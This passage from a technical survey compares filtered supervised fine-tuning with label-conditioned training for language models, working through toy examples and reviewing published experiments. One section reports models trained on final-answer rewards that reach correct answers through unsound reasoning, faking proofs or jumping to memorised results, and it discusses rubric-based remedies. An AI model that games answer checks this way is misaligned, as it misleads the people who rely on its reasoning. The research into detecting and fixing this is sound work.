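where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scale does no harm here, because $Z$ absorbs it. With $r = \log p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the posterior again. Halving $\beta$ squares the chances of a good rating and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.02, 0.31 and 0.67, the same as a second round of filtering. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains, a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a weak one treats the reward almost as certain truth. Ordinary conditional training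 has no such dial.

The objectives also differ in the direction of the KL divergence. SFT and conditional training minimise $\text{KL}(\text{posterior} \,\|\, \text{model})$, while reinforcement learning minimises $\text{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{posterior})$. Both are zero when the model equals the posterior, but a network that can't match the posterior will end up with a different distribution under each. For example, if the network has to give A and C equal probabilities, SFT would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.39 and 0.30, and reinforcement learning would give 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. Filtering and conditioning use the same direction, so this difference doesn't separate them.

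Luo and colleagues choose the direction used in SFT because conditional training needs only raters' verdicts. The reinforcement learning version needs the probability that a rater would give a certain verdict, and with human raters we can only collect the verdicts themselves.

Korbak recommends treating the choice of target distribution and the method of reaching it as separate problems. A trained model can then fail either because the target was wrong or because training didn't get close enough to the right one. The target here can even be reached without training, by sampling responses from the base model until one passes a judge. With A, B and C, this takes $1/0.38 \approx 2.6$ attempts on average. If a chatbot must never swear, the target gives probability zero to texts that contain a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged.

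Korbak distinguishes the result about the optimum from the stronger claim that models trained with RLHF in practice behave like conditional models. There is some reason to doubt the stronger claim, because *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base.

### Filtered SFT as a bound on expected reward

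Qin and Springenberg's lower bound on expected reward concerns reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, go through the proof step by step. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected share of good responses from the trained model. Since the data come from the base model, the proof rewrites $J$ as an average over base responses, each weighted by the ratio

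$$u = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

It then uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive number. With $c$ for the base model's share of good responses, this gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; c\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x, \text{good})}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The only part that training can change is the average of $\log p_\theta$ over the good responses, which is the filtered SFT loss with its sign reversed. Reducing the loss therefore raises the bound. (Zhu and colleagues drop the constants in their final line. This makes no difference to training, but without them the right-hand side is never positive and the bound is trivial.)

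In the example, the bound for the base model equals the true share, 0.38. At the optimum of filtered SFT, the bound guarantees a share of at least 0.51, and the true share is 0.64. For the model that always writes C, the true share is 0.9, but the bound is minus infinity because the model gives zero probability to A and B, which are both in the good pile. So the proof shows that perfect filtered SFT improves on the base model, but not that it finds the model with the highest reward. The same guarantee applies to a model conditioned on "good" if it reaches the same optimum.

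Qin and Springenberg report that their reweighted version of SFT scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. But a tighter bound doesn't always give a better model. Zhu and colleagues prove that Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives more weight to good responses that the model already assigns a high probability, has a tighter bound than SFT. With 10,000 training examples, it averaged 27.8% on mathematics tests, against 16.7% for SFT. On medical questions, it scored 29.2%, below both SFT (33.4%) and the untrained model (31.4%). Zhu and colleagues attribute the low medical score to a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on fewer and fewer examples and drifts away from the base distribution. Adding a KL penalty raised the score to 42.0%. Weighting examples by the model's own probabilities also changes the optimum, so the equivalence with conditional training no longer applies.

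### What can separate the two methods

The least realistic assumption is that the network can fit the distribution after "good" independently of the one after "bad". Real networks share their weights between labels. A network might, for example, be able to learn a different probability of C for each label but have to use the same ratio of A to B for both. Conditional training would fit that ratio to all 8,000 copies of A and B, which gives 5 to 3. After "good", the model would then produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.33, 0.20 and 0.47, and raters would approve of 56% of its responses. Filtered SFT on the same network would fit the ratio only to the examples labelled "good" and reach the full 64%.

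Sharing can also help. If the true ratio of A to B were the same after both labels, the conditional model would estimate it from every copy of A and B, while the filtered model would use only the copies labelled good.

Limited data alone doesn't make the two methods give different models. A model that only memorised frequencies would learn the same thing from three good responses whether or not the data also included seven bad ones under another label. Limited data matters once the network generalises, especially on prompts for which the data contain no good response. The proof doesn't establish whether bad responses help on those prompts, because the data leave the posterior undefined there.

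Both methods also have to use the same labels. If the filter keeps the best of every ten responses while the conditional model learns from a fixed score threshold, their target distributions differ. The targets also differ if there are more than two grades and the filter keeps responses below the grade the model is conditioned on. Suppose raters can also mark responses "excellent", and do so for none of the A responses, 10% of the B responses and 60% of the C responses. A model conditioned on "excellent" should write B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8. If the filter keeps everything rated good or better, the target probabilities for A, B and C are still 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47. Keeping only the excellent responses would restore the match, but would leave just 15% of the data for training.

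A user can also ask for feedback that never occurred in the data, such as a score higher than any in training. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so Luo and colleagues claim their optimum only for feedback that can occur in the data. The network will still generate text, but the proof doesn't determine what that text will be. Filtering for such feedback would leave no examples to finetune on.

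Conditioning and filtering can also give different models when labels apply to parts of a text. Suppose a text has two sentences, and the first can be X or Y with equal probability, both always good. The second sentence is good 90% of the time after X, but only 10% of the time after Y. A filter that keeps texts in which both sentences are good leaves nine that begin with X for every one that begins with Y. If each sentence has its own label instead, the first label is "good" for both X and Y and carries no information about the second sentence. A model conditioned on "good" therefore begins with X and Y equally often. The second label then conditions it to write a good second sentence, even after Y, where good ones are rare.

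The equivalence also depends on the user supplying the label. The filtered model writes good responses 64% of the time without one. Without a label, a conditional model that was also trained on unlabelled copies of the same data should match the base distribution and write good responses 38% of the time. If it was never trained on unlabelled prompts, the proof doesn't cover how it responds to them.

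The proof applies at the minimum of the loss, which real training runs stop short of. Both models start near the base distribution. Every filtered example then moves the model towards the posterior, whereas 62% of the conditional model's examples are bad responses, and it also has to learn what the labels mean. The two models can therefore differ greatly after the same number of steps, even if they would converge with longer training. When Luo and colleagues trained on a fixed set of responses, filtering did slightly better, but the labels also differed, because their conditional model learned from written comments while the filter used only correctness.

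## Faults that conditioning and filtering share

Conditioning and filtering both train a model to imitate whatever went with good labels in the data, including lucky guesses and the kinds of question that happened to attract those labels.

### Right answers reached by luck

Suppose a model can answer a question by reasoning or by guessing. It reasons 30% of the time and gets 80% of those answers right. It guesses the other 70% of the time and gets 25% of those right. A program marks every right answer good and every wrong one bad. Out of 1,000 answers, we would expect:

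| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Guessing | 175 | 525 | 700 |

Of the 415 right answers, 58% came from reasoning and 42% from guessing. Filtered SFT trains a model to imitate these answers, and a conditional model learns to imitate them after the label "good". On new questions, both models therefore reason 58% of the time and guess otherwise. They get about 57% right ($0.58 \times 0.8 + 0.42 \times 0.25$), up from 41.5%, while a model that always reasoned would get 80%.

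It matters that the questions are new, because a perfectly trained model would answer every training question correctly. Those answers don't help it guess correctly on a question it has never seen, so it can carry over only how often to guess.

A good label multiplies the odds of reasoning against guessing by 80/25, or 3.2, whatever the odds were before. If the model had reasoned only 5% of the time before training, it would still guess 86% of the time afterward.

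Real training data contain many such answers. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the usual filter for mathematics as keeping every solution whose final answer is correct. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators read solutions with correct final answers from a small model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards based only on the final answer. In some solutions, the model tested a rule on a few cases and presented it as proven. In others, it failed at every derivation and then wrote down the right result, which Mang and colleagues call a Miracle Step. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these results in pretraining. When they asked for the answer without reasoning, the right one was among the model's 64 top candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with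 63% for problems with other unsound solutions.

Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that the small model had only ever solved this way. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers came from unsound reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Selecting the questions this way makes these rates higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

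### When requesting a high return works

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied the same problem in agents, programs that act in an environment such as a game. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in one episode. A return-conditioned agent, such as Decision Transformer, learns to predict the actions in recorded episodes given each episode's return as a label. After training, the user requests a high return.

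Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that such an agent comes close to the requested return under three conditions, given unlimited data and a network that can fit any distribution. For an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return obtained} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

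Here $\alpha$ is a lower limit on how often the requested return occurs in the data, from any starting point, and $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the chance that an action has an unusual result. If nothing is random, $\epsilon$ is zero, and an agent asked for the best possible return acts optimally. Text generation meets the conditions only in part:

| Condition | In text generation |
|---|---|
| The requested return occurs in the data from every starting point | Holds for prompts with some good answers, fails for prompts with none |
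| Each action has a nearly certain result | Holds when the model writes alone and a program checks the answer; fails when raters are inconsistent, or when a user or search tool replies partway through |
| The request shrinks by the reward already collected | Holds automatically when the only rating comes at the end |

The reasoning example formally meets all three conditions, because the question determines which answers are right. But the model can't work out the right answer, so the success of a guess is effectively random for it. If we treat success as random, and reasoning or guessing as a single step, then $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.415$. The bound is then 1.10, which guarantees nothing because the return can't exceed 1.

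Even a little randomness can greatly reduce performance. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, one action succeeds with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and another with probability $\epsilon$, but the data contain the better action only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an agent asked for success picks each action half the time and so succeeds 50% of the time, while always choosing the better action would succeed 90% of the time.

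With numerical scores, conditioning can do worse than choosing at random. In another example, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and the other gives 1 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing. An agent asked for a return of 1 always chooses the second action and averages 0.1, while choosing at random would average 0.5. Finetuning only on episodes with the top score has the same result. With a good-or-bad label, conditioning at the optimum can't reduce the share of good results in this way.

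Brandfonbrener and colleagues also analyse filtering, in a version that imitates only the few percent of episodes with the highest returns. Its guarantees are essentially the same as those for conditioning, except that filtering leaves fewer examples to learn from, while conditioning requires the agent to learn a more complicated function.

In their experiments, methods that estimate the value of each action beat both conditioning and filtering on most of the benchmark datasets. The gap was widest in maze tasks, where the agent had to combine useful stretches of different episodes. Return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. It did do well on a pen-handling task, where the data consisted of only 25 quite skilled human demonstrations.

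### Labels that average out luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a gambling game. The agent has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third never pays exactly 1. In the episodes that paid 1, the agent took the safe action two thirds of the time and gambled one third of the time. An agent that copies these episodes averages $\frac{2}{3} \times 1 - \frac{1}{3} \times 2.5 \approx -0.17$. It loses money on average when it could have gained 1 every time, and more data doesn't help.

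They prove that this kind of training can reliably achieve a goal only if the goal carries no information about chance events. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened before the environment produces its next state $s_t$, the data must satisfy

$$p(s_t \mid h_t) = p(s_t \mid h_t, \text{goal})$$

The gambling game violates this, because in the episodes that paid 1, every gamble succeeded.

Their repair, ESPER, replaces the labels before training the agent. A network first sorts the episodes into clusters. Its loss favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help a second network predict the environment. Ideally, each cluster holds episodes in which the agent behaved similarly, whether or not it was lucky. ESPER then estimates each cluster's average return and trains an ordinary conditional agent with that average as the label.

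| Task | Labelled with own return | ESPER | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048, a sliding puzzle | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Conservative Q-Learning estimates the value of actions. Paster and colleagues designed all three tasks to involve luck, and the best possible average on each is 1. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes failed to defend the rightmost column, and half the data came from a player who always played there. On robot simulations without luck, ESPER and ordinary return labels performed similarly.

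The same idea would fix the reasoning example. Every reasoned answer, right or wrong, would be labelled 0.8, and every guess would be labelled 0.25. With these labels, a model asked for 0.8 would always reason, and so would a model finetuned only on the answers labelled 0.8.

ESPER itself wouldn't find these clusters in text, though. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, point out that ESPER handles randomness in what happens next but ignores randomness in the reward. When a model writes alone, each step just adds the token it chose to the text, so the only outside randomness is in the verdict. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that when nothing else is random, ESPER puts every episode in its own cluster and returns the original labels.

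Yang and colleagues' alternative also removes information about random rewards from the label, which should help with inconsistent raters. It's less clear that it would help when a program checks the model's guesses, because the verdict on each guess is fixed, even if the model can't reliably predict it.

### Labels that go with the prompt

Confounding arises when the label correlates with the prompt. The model may then rely on the prompt and partly ignore the label. Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, found this confounding in news headlines labelled "short" or "long", with the boundary at 55 characters. A classifier given only the article predicted the label with 73% accuracy, compared with 64% for always answering "long". Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and words such as "petfinder" were associated with short ones.

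They then trained BART, a small pretrained network, on the labelled headlines and requested both lengths for every test article. The generated headline had the requested length 89.6% of the time when that length matched the article's real headline, but only 64.1% of the time when it didn't.

A perfect conditional model wouldn't have this fault. Every training headline labelled "short" is short, so the model would write only short headlines after that label, whatever the article. But training does little to make a real network use a label that it can mostly predict from the article, and few examples have a label that disagrees with what the article suggests.

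Quality labels probably have this problem too, since good answers are more common on easy questions. A conditional model could learn that hard questions get bad answers and keep giving bad answers to them even after the "good" label.

Chai and colleagues didn't train a filtered model for comparison, but we can work out what it would inherit. Suppose the data contain 1,000 articles about technology, 20% of them with short headlines, and 1,000 about pets, 80% of them with short headlines. Filtering for "short" leaves 200 technology articles and 800 pet articles. No long headlines remain, so the model can't learn from this data that technology articles need them. But it sees few short technology headlines, and it may keep any earlier tendency to write long ones. Filtering therefore inherits the skewed mix of prompts but avoids the competition between prompt and label, and may well be the better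 method on this fault.

Chai and colleagues tried two fixes. The first resamples the data, weighting each example by $1/p(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt})$. A short technology headline would get a weight of 5 and a short pet headline 1.25. These weights would also balance the filtered set, since $200 \times 5$ and $800 \times 1.25$ are both 1,000.

The second repair, FAST, has a conditional model write an output for each label that the original text doesn't have. A classifier discards outputs that don't match the requested label, and a new model trains on the original data plus whatever is left. Chai and colleagues tested both repairs on headlines, on sentences from summaries of peer reviews with nine possible purposes, and on search adverts with nine possible selling strategies. The table gives the share of outputs that matched the requested label:

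| Method | Headlines | Review sentences | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Labels and weighted decoding | 82.7% | 83.7% | 77.9% |
| Resampling | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| FAST | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

For review sentences and adverts, the classifier that scored the outputs also selected FAST's training data, which could have inflated FAST's scores. But most of the gain remained when a weaker classifier selected the data. Human judges found a smaller improvement on adverts, from 52.1% to 58.4%.

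FAST assumes that every label makes sense for every prompt. This assumption is hard to meet when the labels rate quality, because balancing them on hard questions would require the model to write good answers to those questions. A model that could do so reliably would have little need for this fix.

### The cost of repairs, and estimating value instead

Resampling needs a model that predicts the label from the prompt. It also repeats rare examples, which Chai and colleagues suspect encourages memorisation. FAST trains the generator twice and discards 25% to 40% of the generator's outputs. Keeping all the outputs lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points and left headline control worse than with ordinary labels.

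One way to avoid rewarding lucky answers is to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to grade solutions against a rubric, which the method requires for every problem, and used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the language model could solve with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

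Another remedy is to repeat the filtering, each time on answers from the latest model. In the reasoning example, the share of right answers rises from 57% after one round to 70% after two and 76% after three. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that a similar procedure, which weights examples by their return, eventually reaches the best policy. The proof holds only without the approximation that a neural network introduces. Every round needs new answers and new verdicts. ESPER avoids the extra rounds but needs a network that predicts the environment well, and its results can vary with the training settings and the clusters it finds.

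Some reinforcement learning methods avoid the error by estimating the value of a choice, which is its average result over all attempts, including failures. Reasoning succeeded in 240 of 300 attempts and guessing in 175 of 700. Filtering deletes the 525 failed guesses, which are the evidence that guessing usually fails. A conditional model learns from them to guess 90% of the time after "bad". One could calculate both success rates from the model's behaviour after each label and the overall share of good answers, but simply requesting "good" uses only its behaviour after that label.

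A developer can also use the value to compute the label. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that controls robots. A separate network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task. An action's advantage is how much better the next few steps turn out than this network predicted. The robot model trains on all the data, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before each action. In the reasoning example, the average success rate is 0.415, so reasoning has an advantage of 0.385 and guessing −0.165. A lucky guess would get a negative label, and both filtering and conditioning on "positive" would produce a model that always reasons.

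On some of the hardest tasks, such as folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. The method also used human corrections and practice on real robots, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone.

This method requires a second network, which Amin and colleagues built on a model with 670 million parameters. For text, a developer can instead have the model complete an answer many times from the same point and count the successes. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) used 16 completions from each point to measure how each reasoning step changed the chance of a right answer. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, the estimates resolved only 2.3% to 24.0% of the differences between neighbouring points. When the true success rate is one half, an estimate from 16 completions has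 a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish reasoning from guessing, but most single steps change the success rate by much less.

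## What finetuning gains from the examples marked bad

In practice, conditioning and filtering can produce different models because a network uses the same weights for good and bad answers. Training on the bad examples can therefore improve the good answers, by teaching what both kinds have in common, or make them worse.

### A thousand solutions, fifty of them right

*Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a failed solution that is mostly correct. A language model with a calculator has to work out what a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Its plan is to convert the minutes to hours and then calculate the pay, and it calls the calculator in the right format. But it enters 50 × 60 × 12 instead of 50 ÷ 60 × 12, so it answers $36,000 instead of $10.

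If 50 of 1,000 solutions like this to various problems are right, filtered SFT trains only on those 50. If one solution in fifty converts minutes to hours, the full set has about 20 conversions, while the right solutions have one on average and a 36% chance of having none. Most of the 20 are in solutions that failed, but they can still show that minutes have to be converted to hours before applying an hourly wage. All 1,000 solutions show how to call the calculator. A model trained with labels can learn these things from every solution, and needs the labels only to learn what separates right solutions from wrong ones, such as whether to divide or multiply by 60.

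To see when this works, split the network's score for a response into a part that ignores the label $f$ and a part that depends on it:

$$\log p(y \mid x, f) = s(x, y) + d_f(x, y) + \text{constant}$$

All 1,000 solutions help to fit $s$. Using the bad solutions this way improves the good answers when training keeps $d_f$ small or simple. It doesn't if $d_f$ can take any form, because the good answers then need their own correction to $s$, which only the 50 good solutions determine. Finetuning probably tends to keep $d_f$ small or simple, since a new label hardly affects the network at first and gains influence only where that lowers the loss.

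The gain also depends on how similar right and wrong solutions are. Suppose about half of solutions state a plan before the first calculation. Estimating that frequency from the 50 right solutions gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, while using all 1,000 gives 1.6. The full set therefore gives the better estimate for right solutions unless right and wrong solutions differ in this habit by more than about 7 points, even though 95% of the set is wrong solutions. A network trained with labels can in principle use all 1,000 solutions to learn the habits that hardly differ between the two groups and learn the others separately for each group, whereas filtering leaves only the 50 right solutions for learning every habit.

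### How bad habits leak into the good mode

Suppose right solutions check their units 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. Unlabelled SFT on all 1,000 solutions would teach the overall rate, 23%. A labelled network has to learn that "good" is an exception to this. If it moved only halfway from 23% to 80%, measured in log-odds, it would check units 52% of the time after "good". The filtered model trains only on right solutions, so the low rate among wrong ones doesn't affect it.

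When good examples are rare, learning how they differ from bad ones does little to lower the training loss. With 50 good solutions in 1,000, the label can reduce the average loss by at most 0.20 nats per solution, compared with 0.69 for an even split. A single token to which the model assigns probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to a solution's loss. Repeating the good examples, or giving them more weight in the loss, raises the 0.20 limit without changing what an ideal model would learn, but it won't help a network that is too small to represent the difference between good and bad solutions.

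The comparison also depends on how long each model trains. If both make the same number of passes through their data, the labelled model in this example gets 20 times as many updates. Matching the number of updates instead means the filtered model trains on each of its solutions 20 times as often and may memorise them. The fairest test stops training each model when it performs best.

### Marking machine-made translations

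Human-translated sentence pairs are scarce, so developers use back-translation to make more from text in a single language, which is plentiful. To train an English-to-German system, for example, they have another system translate ordinary German sentences into English, then pair the machine-made English with the original German. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, put a reserved token in front of the machine-made English and left the human pairs unmarked. When the trained system is used, its input has no token, so it should translate as it learned to from the human pairs.

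| BLEU score | Human pairs only | Machine-made pairs added, unmarked | Machine-made pairs added, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French (41 million human, 39 million machine-made) | 32.8 | 29.2 | 34.1 |
| English to German (5 million, 24 million) | 32.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 |
| English to Romanian (0.6 million, 2.2 million) | 28.3 | 32.6 | 33.0 |

In French, the same extra pairs lowered the score by 3.6 points without the token and raised it by 1.3 with it. Caswell and colleagues ran each French set-up only once, without tuning. They propose that back-translation mixes a helpful signal (genuine text in the target language) with a harmful one (patterns typical of machine translation), and that the token lets the network separate the two. When they added the token while using the German system, its score fell by 2.9 points. The system also copied more words straight from the English (10.7%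 of its output instead of 8.9%), as the machine-made data does.

Caswell and colleagues also tested whether the label itself was responsible. Other researchers had improved back-translation by scrambling and deleting words in the machine-made sentences, and attributed the improvement to greater variety. Caswell's group suspected that scrambling helped only by making these sentences easy to recognise. When they scrambled the human sentences too, so that scrambling no longer distinguished the two kinds, the German score was 32.1. Adding the token to the same scrambled text raised it to 33.5.

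Caswell and colleagues' experiment is a reasonably fair comparison of labelling with deletion. The labels are certain, because the developer knows which sentences a machine wrote. Training length was set in steps rather than passes through the data, and for German and Romanian, the best point in each run was chosen using a separate set of sentences. The labelled runs differ from the runs with deletion mainly in having more data.

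However, the machine-made half of each pair is the input, and the system learns to write the genuine German half, so these pairs aren't really examples of bad answers. Caswell and colleagues also tried the opposite arrangement, genuine English with machine-made German, which is much closer to marking bad answers. In that test, the token made no substantial difference and often lowered the score slightly. With or without it, the German system did worse than one trained on human pairs alone, so deleting the machine-made pairs would have worked better.

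*Tagged Back-Translation* suggests finer labels as a next step. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) tried something similar. It used classifiers to label the human-translated pairs by whether the target side was originally written in the target language or translated into it. This added at most 0.2 BLEU to ordinary tagged back-translation.

### Filtering and labelling by the same score

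In *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020), the bad part of an example is the output. The task, from the WikiBio dataset, is to turn a table of facts about a person into the opening sentence of a biography. In 62% of the examples, the human-written sentence contains information that isn't in the table. A model trained on such pairs learns to invent facts, which is known as hallucination.

Filippova scored every training sentence by the share of its words that don't appear in the table. She divided the examples by score into five equal groups, gave each group its own label, and used the cleanest group's label when generating text. For comparison, she trained the same network on only the cleanest fifth of the data. Both methods use the same score and cutoff, and under ideal conditions would give the same model.

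| Training data | BLEU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanest fifth only | 31.9 | 76.3 | 37.7 |
| All examples, unlabelled | 41.0 | 75.9 | 42.0 |
| All examples, labelled | 36.5 | 79.5 | 40.9 |

Precision and recall here come from PARENT, which checks a sentence against both the table and the human-written version. The labelled model beat the filtered one by 3.2 points on both measures. Since the two methods had the same target, this is the clearest evidence from these experiments that bad examples can improve what a model writes when given the "good" label. But the filtered model was trained on a fifth of the data, and Filippova doesn't report how many updates each model got.

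Human raters found 76% of the labelled model's sentences faithful to the table, compared with 51% for the unlabelled model. The labelled model's sentences covered slightly fewer facts, 4.3 per table instead of 4.5. The raters didn't see the filtered model's output, because its automatic scores were so low.

A second scoring method avoided the loss of coverage. It compares two networks, one given the table and one not, and counts the words that the first predicts wrongly and to which the second assigns a higher probability. In "is a French writer", for instance, "French" is suspicious if the table lists a profession but no nationality. Scoring by word overlap would also penalise "footballer" when the table lists only football clubs, although a reader can infer it. The model trained with labels from the second method covered 4.5 facts, as many as the model trained without labels, and raters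 found 66% of its sentences faithful.

The set-up favours labelling in one respect, because Filippova trained a small LSTM from scratch and deleting four fifths of the data also deleted most of its examples of English. A pretrained model would have lost less. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) also objects that labels on whole examples are unsuited to a fault that arises word by word. If a biography contains one invented nationality, its accurate words get the worse label too.

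### When the label covers almost everything

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found that removing bad examples worked clearly better than labelling them. They tried to stop the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from producing rude or hateful text. They trained one model further on about 150,000 web documents from the least toxic 2% of a large collection. They trained another on about 150,000 random documents, each marked with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token, and gave it the "non-toxic" token when generating text. Both models made three passes over their training data with the same batch size.

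Each model then continued every prompt 25 times, and Perspective API, a widely used classifier, rated the continuations for toxicity. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of harmless prompts, compared with 44% for the labelled model and 23% for the filtered one. For toxic prompts, the figures were 88%, 84% and 59%.

The two models were trained on about the same number of documents for about the same number of updates, but the cutoffs for clean text were very different. Every document in the filtered set had a toxicity score below about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gehman and colleagues called a prompt toxic if it scored above 0.5. If they used the same cutoff for documents, the "non-toxic" token covered about 98% of the collection, and a perfect conditional model given that token would have written almost the same text as a model trained without labels. The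 label also could have reduced the training loss by no more than 0.1 nats per document, so the training signal for learning it would have been weak.

The experiment therefore shows that strict filtering works better than a lax label. Comparing the methods themselves would require giving the cleanest 2% their own label and training each model on the same number of clean documents. The random sample contained only about 3,000 clean documents.

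### OpenChat and the source of an answer

In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) finetuned Meta's open model Llama 2 13B on about 70,000 conversations that chatbot users had shared. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Each conversation has a label naming the model that wrote its answers, and the developers always use the GPT-4 label when they run the finetuned model. They also weighted the GPT-3.5 conversations a tenth as heavily in the loss. The table shows how often each version's answers beat those of older OpenAI models, averaged over three benchmarks judged by language models.

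| Training data | Labels | Weights | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations only | No | No | 64.5% |
| All conversations | No | No | 52.7% |
| All conversations | No | Yes | 60.5% |
| All conversations | Yes | No | 74.0% |
| All conversations | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |

Training with labels alone beat filtering by 9.5 points on average. The paper gives the filtered model's average as 64.5%, but the three scores it lists average 67.9%, so at least one of these figures is wrong. With the higher average, the lead would be 6.1 points. Either way, most of the lead comes from the MT-bench benchmark, where the labelled model scored 52.8% and the filtered model 33.4%.

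The main model made five passes through its data. If the others did too, the filtered model got about a twelfth as many updates as the labelled one, which could explain some of the gap. The labels used for both models were also crude. GPT-3.5 wrote plenty of good answers, and filtering by source removed them along with the bad ones. This makes the result weaker evidence about learning from bad answers, but stronger evidence about the common practical case where labels are only a rough guide to quality.

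The weights on the examples raised the average from 74.0% to 77.3%, although in theory they shouldn't change what the model does after each label. With them, the 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations count as much as 6,400 would, about the same as the 6,000 from GPT-4. This probably helped by keeping the network's shared parameters from fitting GPT-3.5's habits at the expense of GPT-4's.

An extra good example still helped the model much more than an extra mediocre one. The developers found that removing some of the GPT-4 conversations hurt the model more than removing the same percentage of the GPT-3.5 conversations, even though there were over ten times as many from GPT-3.5.

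### Failed attempts by agents

*Learning From Failure*, the source of the babysitting example, tests labels on agents that solve school mathematics problems with a calculator. GPT-3.5 attempted each training problem three times, and a program compared its answers with the correct ones. The researchers then finetuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. After each problem, they added a request for a correct solution if the attempt was right, or an incorrect one if it was wrong. When using the finetuned models, they always requested a correct solution. The scores are the average percentage of right answers on four tests.

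| Model | Right solutions | Right only | Right and wrong, unlabelled | Right and wrong, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7B | 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 13B | 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13B | 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

Training on labelled failures works better than deleting them in every row, but the lead shrinks from 8.7 points to 0.5 as the model and the number of correct solutions grow. In the first row, most of the gain came from including the failures, and labelling them added only 1.2 points. In the last row, the failures improved the model slightly when they were labelled but made it worse when they were not.

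Both kinds of model made two passes through their data, with 64 examples per update. The filtered model trained on 2,000 solutions and got only about 60 updates, while the labelled model also trained on 10,000 failures and got about 375. The filtered model may just have stopped training too early.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that extra updates can't be the whole explanation. They replaced GPT-3.5's failures with 10,000 from a finetuned Llama 2 7B and kept the labels. The number of updates stayed the same, but the 7B model scored 52.7 with 2,000 right solutions and 58.0 with 5,000, which is 3.2 and 6.2 points worse than with the failures deleted. So labelling poor examples as bad didn't stop them from harming the model's output under the good label, and the benefit of the earlier failures depended on GPT-3.5 having written them. Its wrong solutions probably contained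 better reasoning than the smaller model could produce.

Training on failed solutions also made the agents worse at using their calculator. The successful training solutions had errors in 4.0% of tool calls, and the full set, which included failures, had errors in 15.3%. The 7B agent made errors in 3.6% of its calls after training on successes only, 10.5% with unlabelled failures added, and 7.9% with labelled failures added. Labelling the failures thus removed a little over a third of the extra errors. The agent trained with labelled failures still solved 46.9% of the problems in the main test, compared with 35.6% for the agent trained on successes only, so what it learned about reasoning outweighed its extra tool errors.

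In *NAT*, the later published version of this work, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) used a lower learning rate and three passes over the training data. On the same four tests, a 7B model averaged 51.0 when trained on right solutions only, 54.9 when unlabelled failures were added and 55.9 when the failures were labelled. Chain of Hindsight, which puts a right and a wrong solution into the same training text, averaged 50.1.

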